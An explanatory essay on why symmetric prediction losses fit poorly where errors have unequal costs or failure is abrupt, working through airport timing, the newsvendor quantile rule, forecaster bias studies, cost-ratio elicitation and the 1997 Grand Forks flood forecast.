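# Symmetric prediction losses where errors have unequal costs and failure is abrupt

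## What the argument claims

Engineers usually train a predictive model by minimising a loss function, a rule that scores each prediction against what happened, with lower scores better. The most common loss functions are symmetric, meaning they penalise overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. In practice, errors in one direction often do more harm. A flood forecast that is a metre too low leaves a town unwarned, which is worse than wasting sandbags because the forecast was a metre too high. Harm can also increase abruptly, as when a bridge carries each extra tonne without trouble until it reaches the load at which it breaks. Statisticians, engineers and AI safety researchers have each used this mismatch between loss and harm to argue that average, symmetric scoring suits such domains badly.

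The standard everyday example is allowing time to catch a flight. According to a 2011 Econlib column, the labour economist Finis Welch remarked that without an asymmetric loss function you would miss half your flights. If arriving 30 minutes late were no worse than arriving 30 minutes early, a traveller would aim for the middle and be late about as often as early. Koster, Kroes and Verhoef (2011), in *Travel time variability and airport accessibility*, estimated what air travellers would pay to avoid early arrival, late arrival and the chance of missing the plane. *A Practical Method to Estimate the Benefits of Improved Road* describes their model as starting with the usual costs, which grow with each minute early or late. The model then adds a penalty for missing the flight, so the total cost jumps at that point.

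For example, suppose ten past trips to the airport took 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 80 and 100 minutes, and the next trip is equally likely to match any of them. Each minute of waiting costs 1 unit. Missing the flight costs a flat 300, or 150 if a cheap later flight is available.

| Minutes allowed | Flights missed in ten | Average wait | Average cost, missed flight = 150 | Average cost, missed flight = 300 |
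|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (the median) | 4 | 3.5 | 63.5 | 123.5 |
| 60 (the mean) | 3 | 6.5 | 51.5 | 96.5 |
| 65 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 80 | 1 | 22 | 37 | 52 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A traveller who plans on the mean misses three flights in ten. At the higher price the best plan is 100 minutes, which is a poor prediction of how long the trip will take. At the lower price the best plan is 80 minutes, and the traveller should expect to miss one flight in ten. A reader of the Econlib column knew someone who made the same argument, that if you never miss a flight, you are wasting too much time at the airport.

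Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest average loss, and the usual losses count an error the same in either direction.
2. In some domains an error one way costs far more than an error the other way, or the cost jumps once some quantity passes a limit.
3. A model that does best on one measure need not do well on another.
4. So a model trained in the usual way is unfit for those domains.

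The premises are fairly safe to accept, but the conclusion is too vague to judge. The traveller in the table found a good plan from an ordinary record of past trips by changing only which number to act on. Whether that is always possible depends on what "unfit" means, and defining it requires some terms.

### The terms

A point prediction is a single number used as the forecast, such as "60 minutes". A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, which here means 10% to each of the ten recorded trips. Expected loss is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the loss is the absolute error in minutes, the expected loss is 13 for a prediction of 60 and 12 for a prediction of 55. Although 55 is the worse plan, it is the better prediction by that measure.

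Decision cost is what an action costs in the world once the outcome is known, such as the 300 units for a missed flight. It is distinct from the training loss, though the literature calls both "loss". The *Loss Functions* entry (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences defines loss as the cost that arises when a forecast differs from the actual value. In machine learning, "loss" more often means whatever the training procedure minimises. A decision rule turns a prediction into an action, given the costs. The traveller's rule is to allow the time with the lowest average cost. A failure threshold is a value beyond which the decision cost jumps instead of growing gradually, such as the gate's closing time.

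Probability forecasts need their own kind of loss, called a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their probabilities. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The airport trip has a 30% chance of taking more than an hour, so stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 10% gives 0.25. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For a calibrated forecaster, the trip is slow on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of a slow trip.

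### Three meanings of "symmetric"

The word "symmetric" covers three properties, and a loss can have one of them without the others.

In one sense, a loss is symmetric if over-prediction and under-prediction of the same size get the same penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls squared error and absolute error symmetric because swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. Absolute percentage error is not symmetric. Forecasting 50 when the outcome is 100 is a 50% error, while forecasting 100 when the outcome is 50 is a 100% error. Businesses use this measure widely, according to the surveys Gneiting collects, so premise 1 is slightly overstated even for point predictions.

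When a classifier chooses among categories, the zero-one loss is 1 for any wrong label and 0 for a right one, so a missed fire counts the same as a false alarm. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Missing a fire then costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the ratio is 5,000, so the right costs depend on who uses the alarm.

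The last concerns how training cases are weighted. Training ordinarily minimises the plain average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(h(X_i),Y_i)$, where $\ell$ is the loss, $h(X_i)$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $Y_i$ is what happened. Every case has weight $1/n$, however serious an error on it would be. An engineer could put Seldin's unequal cost table into that average and still weight all the cases alike. The engineer could also keep the zero-one loss, which treats the classes alike, and weight each house by its value.

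Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, scores a forecast by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Without added weights it treats all classes and cases alike, but it is not symmetric between understating and overstating a probability. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%. Compared with a forecast of 10%, a forecast of 5% adds 0.021 to the expected score (in natural logarithms) and a forecast of 15% adds 0.011, so understating by five points adds nearly twice as much as overstating by five. This difference depends only on the probabilities, not on how much harm each error would cause.

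Cross-entropy, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the logarithmic score, is a strictly proper scoring rule. A model that minimised expected cross-entropy would report the true probability of fire, and the homeowner could then apply any cost table without retraining the model. On Seldin's figures, calling the brigade is cheaper once that probability passes about 1 in 1,500, or about 1 in 5,000 for the more expensive house. An objection to "symmetric training" that holds for squared error may therefore not apply to cross-entropy, at least for an ideal model.

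### Three claims of increasing strength

People who object to symmetric losses may be making any of three claims:

1. The number that a symmetric loss produces is the wrong number to act on.
2. Symmetric training leaves the model ignorant where mistakes matter most, so no later step can repair it.
3. Expected cost is itself the wrong criterion when failure is abrupt or irreversible.

Claim 1 is the most modest, and the flight table is an example of it. Forecasting the mean of the predictive distribution minimises expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, but neither forecast necessarily minimises cost. Gneiting shows how much the choice of error measure can matter, using a simulated, highly volatile asset. A "statistician" who knows how the simulation works forecasts the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000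 forecasts, the statistician has the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). If the statistician uses the same knowledge to forecast the median instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

Statisticians and engineers mostly argue at this level. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026), a statistics paper on choosing models for a particular purpose, gives flood levels as a case where underestimation may be the worse error. It offers the linex loss, $L(u)=e^{cu}-cu-1$, where $u$ is the estimate minus the true value and a negative $c$ penalises underestimates more heavily. With $c=-1$, the loss is about 4.4 for an estimate two units too low and about 1.1 for one two units too high. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026), an engineering paper on forecasting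 how long a machine will last, uses mean squared error because the mathematics is tractable, but acknowledges an alternative score that penalises late predictions more heavily than early ones. According to *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, the best forecast is deliberately biased, by an amount that generally changes over time as the outcome becomes more or less volatile.

Claim 1 is supported when people act directly on a model's point prediction and a different number, calculated from the same model and the actual costs, would have cost them less. It is weaker when the costs are close to even, when outcomes vary so little that all the candidate numbers are nearly the same, or when someone already applies a decision rule.

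Claim 2 is about the model's knowledge, and in its pure form it conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, which implies that the exact posterior (the probabilities that follow from the data and the model's assumptions) is enough for choosing the best action under any costs. Anyone defending the claim has to show where real models fall short of that ideal. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, attribute the shortfall to approximation. Changing the costs doesn't change the exact posterior, but it may change which approximation to it is best. In their example, an operator has noisy readings of a nuclear reactor's temperature. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one above the meltdown point. A single bell curve fitted without regard to costs can miss the small hump, so the operator leaves the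 reactor running when using the full posterior would have led them to shut it down. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) makes the more general point that standard approximation methods don't guarantee accuracy in the regions that are critical for the decision.

Even among proper scoring rules, the choice of loss matters whenever the model is imperfect, which in practice is always. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

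A second source of ignorance is scarce data, which can easily be mistaken for a fault in the loss. Kush Varshney, speaking in the Carnegie Council's *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, describes regions with so few examples that the algorithm "has to fill in things there without any information". Giving more weight to ten recorded disasters does not add an eleventh example. A fair test of claim 2 therefore trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, once with an unweighted loss and once with the costs built in, gives each the best decision rule available, and compares the costs of the resulting decisions. The result supports the claim if the cost-weighted model does better, and counts against it if the two tie or the weighted model does worse, as *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports for two applications.

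Claim 3 would hold even with a perfect model and a perfect decision rule. Abruptness alone does not establish it, since the flight table contains a jump of 300 units and the expected-cost calculation handled it without difficulty. The claim also needs either a loss that nobody can recover from, so there are no later gains to average it against, or a probability of failure that nobody can estimate well enough to include in the calculation.

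AI safety researchers come closest to this position. Paul Christiano's "learning with catastrophes", for instance, treats some failures as unacceptable even once. The fullest recent statement about standards of evidence is Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, while safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. It also has to bound the worst outcomes when those are rare, thinly sampled and partly caused by adversaries. Navaie proposes eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims, including independent verification. In a pilot, Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers; four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the pilot suggests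 that independent checks are uncommon but supports few other conclusions.

Navaie writes about the evidence that researchers publish and makes no claim about training losses, so applying the argument to training losses is an inference. Part of the paper's case also supports less than claim 3. Navaie argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This is true, but anyone who minimises expected cost would agree, because a one-in-a-thousand failure with a cost of a million units adds a thousand to the average. The example is therefore an objection to accuracy as a measure, but not to expected cost. Navaie's stronger point is that the inputs to a capable AI system are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails. For the same reason, Navaie cites commercial aviation's target, a catastrophic-failure probability below $10^{-9}$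 per flight-hour, only as an analogy. Alignment has no comparable record of failures from which to set such a number.

Claim 3 would gain support from a case where the costs and probabilities are right and the decision minimises expected cost, but there is still good reason to reject that decision. Evidence that the probabilities of rare, extreme outcomes are too uncertain to give a usable expected cost would also support it. The claim would be weaker if entering the full cost of an irreversible failure in the table led to the same choices as the rival criterion, such as a ceiling on the probability of failure. It would also be weaker if the rival criterion required precautions that its own defenders would refuse to take, just as a traveller determined never to miss a flight might have to sleep at the airport.

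## Comparing what the training loss rewards with what errors cost

Claim 1, that a symmetric loss yields the wrong number to act on, is the easiest of the three to test. The test is to find the forecast that minimises the training loss and the action that minimises the decision cost, then measure how much the decision cost rises when the forecast is used in place of that action.

### Which forecast minimises which loss

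Write $Y$ for the uncertain outcome, $a$ for the forecast, $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$, and $F(a)$ for the probability that $Y$ turns out at or below $a$. Expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E(a-Y)^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(a-\mu)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the second part, which vanishes when $a=\mu$. Squared error therefore leads to the mean.

Raising a travel-time forecast by one minute reduces the absolute error by a minute if the trip takes longer than the forecast, and increases it by a minute if the trip is shorter. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the travel time is more likely than not to exceed it. The expected error stops falling at the median, where $F(a)=1/2$.

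The pinball loss is $q$ per unit of error when the forecast is too low and $1-q$ per unit when it is too high, where $q$ is between 0 and 1.

$$L_q(a,Y)=\begin{cases}q\,(Y-a) & \text{if } Y\ge a\\ (1-q)(a-Y) & \text{if } Y<a\end{cases}$$

Raising the forecast $a$ slightly reduces the cost by $q$ per unit with probability $1-F(a)$ and increases it by $1-q$ per unit with probability $F(a)$. The expected reduction equals the expected increase when $q(1-F(a))=(1-q)F(a)$, or $F(a)=q$. The best forecast is therefore the $q$-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability $q$. At $q=0.9$, the cost of underestimating by one unit is nine times that of overestimating by one unit, and the outcome exceeds the best forecast one time in ten.

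Squared error has an asymmetric version too, with weight $\tau$ on the squared error when the forecast is too low and $1-\tau$ when it is too high. Statisticians call the forecast that minimises it the $\tau$-expectile. It satisfies

$$\tau\,E[(Y-a)^+]=(1-\tau)\,E[(a-Y)^+],$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A quantile depends on how often the outcome exceeds the forecast, while an expectile also depends on by how much.

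For the linex loss from the previous section, $L(u)=e^{cu}-cu-1$ with $u=a-Y$, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$a^*=-\frac{1}{c}\log E\left[e^{-cY}\right].$$

If $Y$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals $\mu-c\sigma^2/2$. A negative $c$ pushes the forecast above the mean, and further above it when the outcome is more uncertain. As $c$ approaches zero, the forecast returns to the mean. For models without a simple formula, *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (Dixit, Holan and Wikle, 2024) averages $e^{-cY}$ over many simulated outcomes.

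Applied to the ten trips to the airport, the five losses give these forecasts:

| Loss | Forecast that minimises it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 60 |
| Absolute error | Median | 55 |
| Pinball, $q=0.85$ | 85% quantile | 80 |
| Asymmetric squared error, $\tau=0.85$ | 85% expectile | 74.5 |
| Linex, $c=-0.1$ | $-\frac{1}{c}\log E[e^{-cY}]$ | 79 |

All five come from the same ten records. If the longest trip had taken 200 minutes instead of 100, the 85% quantile would still be 80, but the expectile would rise to about 111. Someone whose costs grow with the size of the error might want that sensitivity, though a single unusual record would then change the plan a lot.

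Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, points out that the mean and the median coincide for common symmetric, single-peaked distributions such as the normal. Switching from squared to absolute error therefore doesn't change the best forecast for these distributions. Unequal error costs still move the best forecast away from the centre of such a distribution.

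These results accumulated over about four decades. Clive Granger's 1969 work on general costs of forecast error is the usual starting point in economics. Hal Varian introduced the linex loss in 1975 for valuing real estate, where, as Dixit and colleagues explain, a house priced too low sells quickly at a loss and one priced too high may not sell at all. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett defined the pinball loss in 1978 for quantile regression, which trains a model to output a chosen quantile directly. Arnold Zellner published the linex predictor in 1986. Gneiting's 2011 paper on point forecasts used this kind of result to argue that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the scoring rule in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, because otherwise the forecaster can't tell which number to report.

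### The stock-ordering rule

The standard way to get from costs to a quantile is the newsvendor problem. A shop orders $a$ newspapers before it knows the demand $Y$. Each copy too few costs $c_u$ in lost profit and each copy too many costs $c_o$. One more copy saves $c_u$ if demand exceeds the order, which has probability $1-F(a)$, and wastes $c_o$ otherwise. The shop should keep adding copies until the two sides balance:

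$$c_u\,(1-F(a))=c_o\,F(a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(a^*)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The shop's cost is a pinball loss in money units, with $q=c_u/(c_u+c_o)$.

Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, a missing copy costs 9 and an unsold copy costs 1. The rule gives the 90% quantile, which is $100+1.28\times 20$, or about 125.6. For an order $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the expected cost is

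$$\sigma\left[(c_u+c_o)\,\varphi(z)+z\,\big(c_o\Phi(z)-c_u(1-\Phi(z))\big)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The second term is zero when $z=0$, and it is zero again at the best order.

| Order | Expected copies short | Expected copies unsold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 7.98 | 7.98 | 79.8 |
| 125.6 (the 90% quantile) | 0.95 | 26.6 | 35.1 |

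Ordering the mean costs more than twice as much as ordering 125.6. But 125.6 is a worse prediction of demand, with a root-mean-square error of 32.5 compared with 20 for the mean, so a shop that chose its order by squared error would choose the more expensive plan.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) applies the same reasoning to weather. A user pays $C$ for each unit of protection and loses $L$ for each unit by which the weather exceeds that protection. The cheapest level of protection is the $1-C/L$ quantile. For a yes/no precaution, acting is cheaper when the probability of the event is above $C/L$. The paper mentions electricity grid operators, who must decide how much reserve power to hold against errors in wind and solar forecasts. A weather service can give such users the quantile they need, or the whole predictive distribution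 so that each user can pick their own.

### When the mean is the right number

The newsvendor's cost is two straight lines that meet at a corner, where demand equals the order. Because of this corner, the shop can't plan on mean demand alone. A decision-maker needs only the mean when the cost is a single straight line in the uncertain quantity.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on training models for the decisions that depend on them, shows why predicting the mean is enough when the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity. Let $w$ list how much of each item to buy and let $c$ list the uncertain unit prices. Then $E[c^\top w]=E[c]^\top w$, so the expected bill equals the bill at expected prices. In Liu's example, a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road with a random cost. The second road is better whenever its mean cost is below 1, however skewed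 that cost may be. Training on squared error teaches a model to predict this mean, which is the number the driver needs. The mean is also the right prediction for quadratic costs, and control engineers rely heavily on this.

The exception applies only to the quantity that the cost depends on linearly, which may not be the quantity that the model predicts. If flood damage grows with the square of the water's height, a planner who cares about expected damage needs the mean of the squared height, which is larger than the square of the mean height. Cressie points out that, in general, the best prediction of a function of $Y$ is usually not that function applied to the best prediction of $Y$. In the airport data, the square of the mean is 3,600 and the mean of the squares is 3,890.

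The exception also fails when the uncertainty affects what is possible as well as what it costs. For example, a staffing plan that can meet average demand may fail on many actual days. The exception also fails when someone can adapt after learning the prices, because the option to switch suppliers is worth more when prices vary, and an average price leaves out that variation. Liu reports a further limit on the newsvendor rule. With one product, a single well-chosen number can replace the whole distribution, but for some problems with several products, no point forecast of demand leads to the best order, so the planner needs the predictive distribution.

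Even with linear costs, the model has to get the mean right where the decision depends on it. In another of Liu's examples, least squares fits a straight line to curved data. This line has a higher $R^2$ than a second candidate line, but using it means switching roads when the input is about 4, whereas the second line gives the correct switching point of about 1.

### Forecasters who already lean one way

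If errors in one direction harm forecasters more, their published forecasts should be biased in the other direction. Economists have looked for this bias, partly to settle an old argument about whether forecasters are rational. Surveys of forecasters often show systematic errors, which many researchers took as evidence of irrationality. But the standard test assumed squared-error loss, under which a rational forecaster reports the mean and has errors that average zero.

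In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) assumed that forecasts were rational and asked which loss function would explain them. Their applications included IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries. Allowing for asymmetric loss could change whether those forecasts were judged rational.

Their method uses a family of losses with a parameter $\alpha$, which is the weight on forecasts that are too low, while $1-\alpha$ is the weight on forecasts that are too high. In the squared-error version, a rational forecaster's errors $e$ (outcome minus forecast) satisfy $E[e]=(1-2\alpha)\,E|e|$. Rearranging gives

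$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{E[e]}{E|e|}\right).$$

Suppose outcomes exceed a forecaster's predictions by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the typical absolute error is 3 points. Then $\alpha=0.4$, and the forecaster behaves as if overprediction were 1.5 times as costly as underprediction.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005), a second paper by the same three economists, gives the fullest numbers. It studied forecasts of growth in US nominal output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. Participants are anonymous and get no instructions on what to aim for. The paper covered the 108 forecasters who had taken part in at least 20 quarters. Outcomes were higher than forecast on average for 90 of the 108, and the average error was 0.60 percentage points at an annual rate. Under squared error, the hypothesis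 of no bias was rejected for 29 forecasters at the 5% level and for 11 at the 1% level. Once the test allowed for asymmetric loss, rejections of rationality fell to close to 5%, about what chance would produce. Most estimates implied that overpredicting growth was worse for forecasters than underpredicting it, and a modest asymmetry was enough to explain the bias.

The lean in the forecasts is well documented, but it is much less certain that it reflects the ratio of error costs. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence of rationality. They also mention that forecasters may shade their numbers to impress clients, a motive unrelated to what errors cost the users.

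The cost ratio inferred from a decision depends on the family of losses that the researcher assumes. In the newsvendor example, someone who sees only the order of 125.6 could infer a linear cost with shortages nine times as expensive as surpluses. The same order also minimises an asymmetric squared error with shortages weighted 28 times as heavily as surpluses, or a linex loss with $c=-0.128$.

Later work adds to the doubt. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method over rolling periods to the same survey and to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. They found that the asymmetry changed in both degree and direction over time. Real costs may change too, but a ratio that reverses direction is an uncertain guide to next year's costs. Grolmusz (2023), in a doctoral thesis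 chapter written with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, discusses what they call a serious identification problem in estimating the 2005 paper's asymmetry parameter, meaning that the data may not single out one value.

In some businesses the costs are easier to observe. A call centre pays idle staff when it forecasts too many calls and keeps customers waiting when it forecasts too few. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, compared 47 forecasts of daily calls, using the flexible loss function described above and a measure of the money a manager would earn. Their main data came from an Italian energy company that received about 31,000 calls a day, and they repeated the work for a bank in Israel and another in the United States. They preferred models that tracked changes in the volatility of calls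 as well as in the average.

Volatility matters here because a quantile depends on the spread. If the newsvendor believed the standard deviation was 10 when it was 20, the order would be 112.8 and the expected cost would rise from 35.1 to 44.4, even if the cost ratio and the mean were right.

Engineers have written the asymmetry into the scoring of remaining-life predictions, as in a 2008 data competition that used simulated jet-engine failures from NASA. Let $d$ be the predicted remaining life minus the actual remaining life, in operating cycles. A positive $d$ means that the engine fails sooner than predicted. The score for one engine is

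$$s(d)=\begin{cases}e^{-d/13}-1 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (early)}\\ e^{d/10}-1 & \text{if } d\ge 0 \text{ (late)}\end{cases}$$

and the total is the sum over all engines, with lower totals better.

| Error in cycles | Score if early | Score if late | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 45.8 | 147.4 | 3.2 |

*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* reports that models trained on the 100 engines in one subset of the NASA data typically reach a root-mean-square error of 12 to 14 cycles. A prediction 13 cycles late scores 2.7 and one 13 cycles early scores 1.7, so the late error is penalized about 1.6 times as much. An engine failure presumably costs far more than 1.6 times as much as an early overhaul. For an engine whose remaining life is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cycles,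 the best-scoring prediction is only about 6 cycles below the mean. The score's exponential growth has a larger effect than its asymmetry. One prediction that is 50 cycles late adds as much to the total as 55 predictions that are each 13 cycles late, so a few large errors can decide how models rank. The formula does not tie its constants, 10 and 13, to maintenance costs, so an airline would need to substitute its own.

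Ordinary error measures do not show the direction of error. In *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*, Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) show one model that consistently underestimates and another that consistently overestimates. The two have similar mean absolute errors (9.02 and 9.34) and root-mean-square errors (10.57 and 10.94). If the models predicted remaining engine life, only the one that overestimates would leave worn parts in service.

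The same authors trained two otherwise identical neural networks to predict remaining life from 10,000 synthetic machine records. One network's loss penalised overestimates about six times as heavily as underestimates, and the other's about twice as heavily. The network with the heavier penalty also had the lower root-mean-square error, 32.85 against 33.55. Theory predicts the reverse for well-fitted models, since the more balanced loss should put predictions closer to the mean. Both networks explained little of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.14 and 0.10), and they were tested on a single split of the data, so the result may be a quirk of training. The authors did not calculate the cost of either network's errors, so the experiment can't show how much money the heavier penalty would save.

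### Eliciting the cost ratio

Past forecasts and off-the-shelf scores are poor guides to the cost ratio. It is usually better to ask the people who bear the costs. The following procedure fits in one meeting.

1. Name the action, its unit and who pays. "How many nurses to schedule for Saturday night" is specific enough; "how accurate the forecast should be" isn't.
2. Suppose the plan fell one unit short, and ask what one more unit would have saved after paying for it. The answer is $c_u$. Then suppose the plan was one unit too large, and ask what one fewer would have saved. The answer is $c_o$.
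3. Ask again about errors of ten units and fifty. If the cost per unit stays roughly constant, the quantile rule fits. If it climbs steadily, an asymmetric squared or linex loss fits better. If it jumps, there is a failure threshold, and a ratio alone can't set the plan.
4. Work out $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$ and read it back as a frequency: "With this plan you will run short about one Saturday in ten." Someone who finds that unacceptable has probably left a cost out.
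5. Repeat the calculation for the highest and lowest ratios that the people in the room find believable, and compare the plans.

An exact answer is rarely necessary. In the newsvendor example the true ratio is 9 to 1, and the shop could have used any of these instead:

| Ratio used, shortage to surplus | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (reversed) | 74.4 | 240.1 |
| 1 to 1 | 100 | 79.8 |
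| 3 to 1 | 113.5 | 43.3 |
| 9 to 1 (true) | 125.6 | 35.1 |
| 19 to 1 | 132.9 | 37.1 |
| 99 to 1 | 146.5 | 47.2 |

A shop that guesses a cost ratio of 3 to 1 pays 23% more than it needs to. One that overstates the ratio elevenfold pays only 34% more, while one that ignores the asymmetry pays more than double. These figures assume that the shop knows the distribution of demand. With a ratio of 999 to 1, it would need the 99.9% quantile of that distribution, and few businesses have enough records to estimate it.

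A common mistake in step 2 is to forget to subtract the purchase cost of the missing unit from the cost of a lost sale. If a copy costs 1 to buy and a lost sale costs 2, a shortage costs a net 1 and the shop should order the median of demand. Using the full 2 gives the 67% quantile instead. The mistake matters less as the cost of a lost sale rises. If a lost sale costs 10, the correct quantile is 90% and the mistaken one is 91%.

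Spending figures can also mislead. Cressie quotes the head of the Insurance Council of Australia, who said after the 2022 floods that typically 3% of disaster money goes on prevention and planning and 97% on clean-up. Cressie suggests that one might therefore predict a river's crest with the 97% quantile. For a normal distribution, this is the mean plus 1.88 standard deviations, which is also the best prediction under a linex loss with $c=-3.76/\sigma$. This gives a cautious forecast quickly, but the split describes total budgets, whereas the choice of quantile should depend on the cost of one more unit of error in each direction. If the government doubled its spending on prevention, the split would imply a lower quantile, even if an unexpected metre of water did as much damage as before.

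An analyst also can't find the ratio by tuning it on the training data. As $c$ approaches zero, the linex loss approaches zero for every error, so searching for the $c$ with the lowest average loss drives $c$ to zero and removes the asymmetry. Dixit and colleagues also reject this approach. Someone who knows the consequences of the errors has to set the asymmetry.

Reversing the ratio is the most expensive mistake in the table. It is easy to make because some authors define error as forecast minus outcome and others as outcome minus forecast. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give the correct formula for the pinball loss, but their next sentence assigns the two weights to the wrong directions of error. If a unit of shortage costs more than a unit of surplus, the plan must not fall below the median, and checking this catches the reversal.

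## Setting a safety margin at a failure threshold

When the cost of an error jumps at a threshold, as it does when a river passes the top of a levee, a planner can't set the plan from the ratio of error costs alone. The planner also has to choose a safety margin, the distance between the planned value and the failure threshold.

### The Grand Forks flood of 1997

In late February 1997, the National Weather Service issued two forecasts for the spring crest of the Red River at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river from Grand Forks, North Dakota. It predicted 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet. According to FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), the levees could protect the city to 52 feet. That was 49 feet plus 3 feet of freeboard, which is height added as a safety margin.

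The river crested at 54.35 feet. About 90% of Grand Forks' 52,500 residents evacuated, and the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes. The National Weather Service's *North Central US Flooding Red River Basin April1997* (1998), a summary of the agency's review of its own work, puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributes no deaths directly to the flood.

Part of the forecast error came from a blizzard on 5 and 6 April that brought one to three inches of precipitation. The agency's method had no scenario for a wetter spring than normal. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* concluded that the river would generally not have exceeded the outlooks without the blizzard.

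The rest came from converting flow into height with a rating curve, which hydrologists draw from past measurements. The 1997 flood exceeded the measured range of the curve, so the forecasting software extrapolated. The National Weather Service found that its simulated flow was close to the flow measured at the river's peak, but the predicted height was about 3.8 feet too low. The reviewers attributed 2.0 feet of this to the very flat channel, where the river can stand at different heights for the same flow as a flood rises and falls. They attributed 0.8 feet to bridges and 0.4 feet to a missed early peak in the flow, and 0.6 feet remained unexplained. The curve was least reliable at the record heights that threatened the levees.

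The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in 6 of 12 outlooks since 1980 (5 of 11 excluding 1997). But many users misread 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible crests. The 49-foot figure reassured some of them because the city had survived 48.8 feet in 1979.

Roger Pielke, who studied how officials used the forecasts, found the same confusion. *The Grand Forks Herald* reported on 8 April that experts were forecasting a "maximum" of 49 feet. Officials' guesses at the uncertainty ranged from 1 to 6 feet. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page in the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century* that quotes Pielke's analysis, uses the record of earlier predictions to estimate the uncertainty at about 10%, or 4.9 feet. Adding that to 49 gives 53.9 feet, close to the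 actual crest.

A rough calculation shows how thin the 3-foot margin was. Suppose the actual river level was normally distributed around the forecast of 49 feet. The chance of the river passing 52 feet was then 27% if "about 10%" meant one standard deviation, or 11% if it meant two.

As the river rose, the agency raised its forecast in steps, from 50 feet on 14 April to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. Crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to switch to protecting critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed at river heights between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

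According to the textbook page, Pielke (1999), in *Who decides?*, concluded that the agency should learn and communicate the uncertainty of its forecasts, and that local officials should decide how much risk to run. Under that division of labour, the forecaster supplies a predictive distribution and the city uses it to choose the margin, but in 1997 the city had no such distribution.

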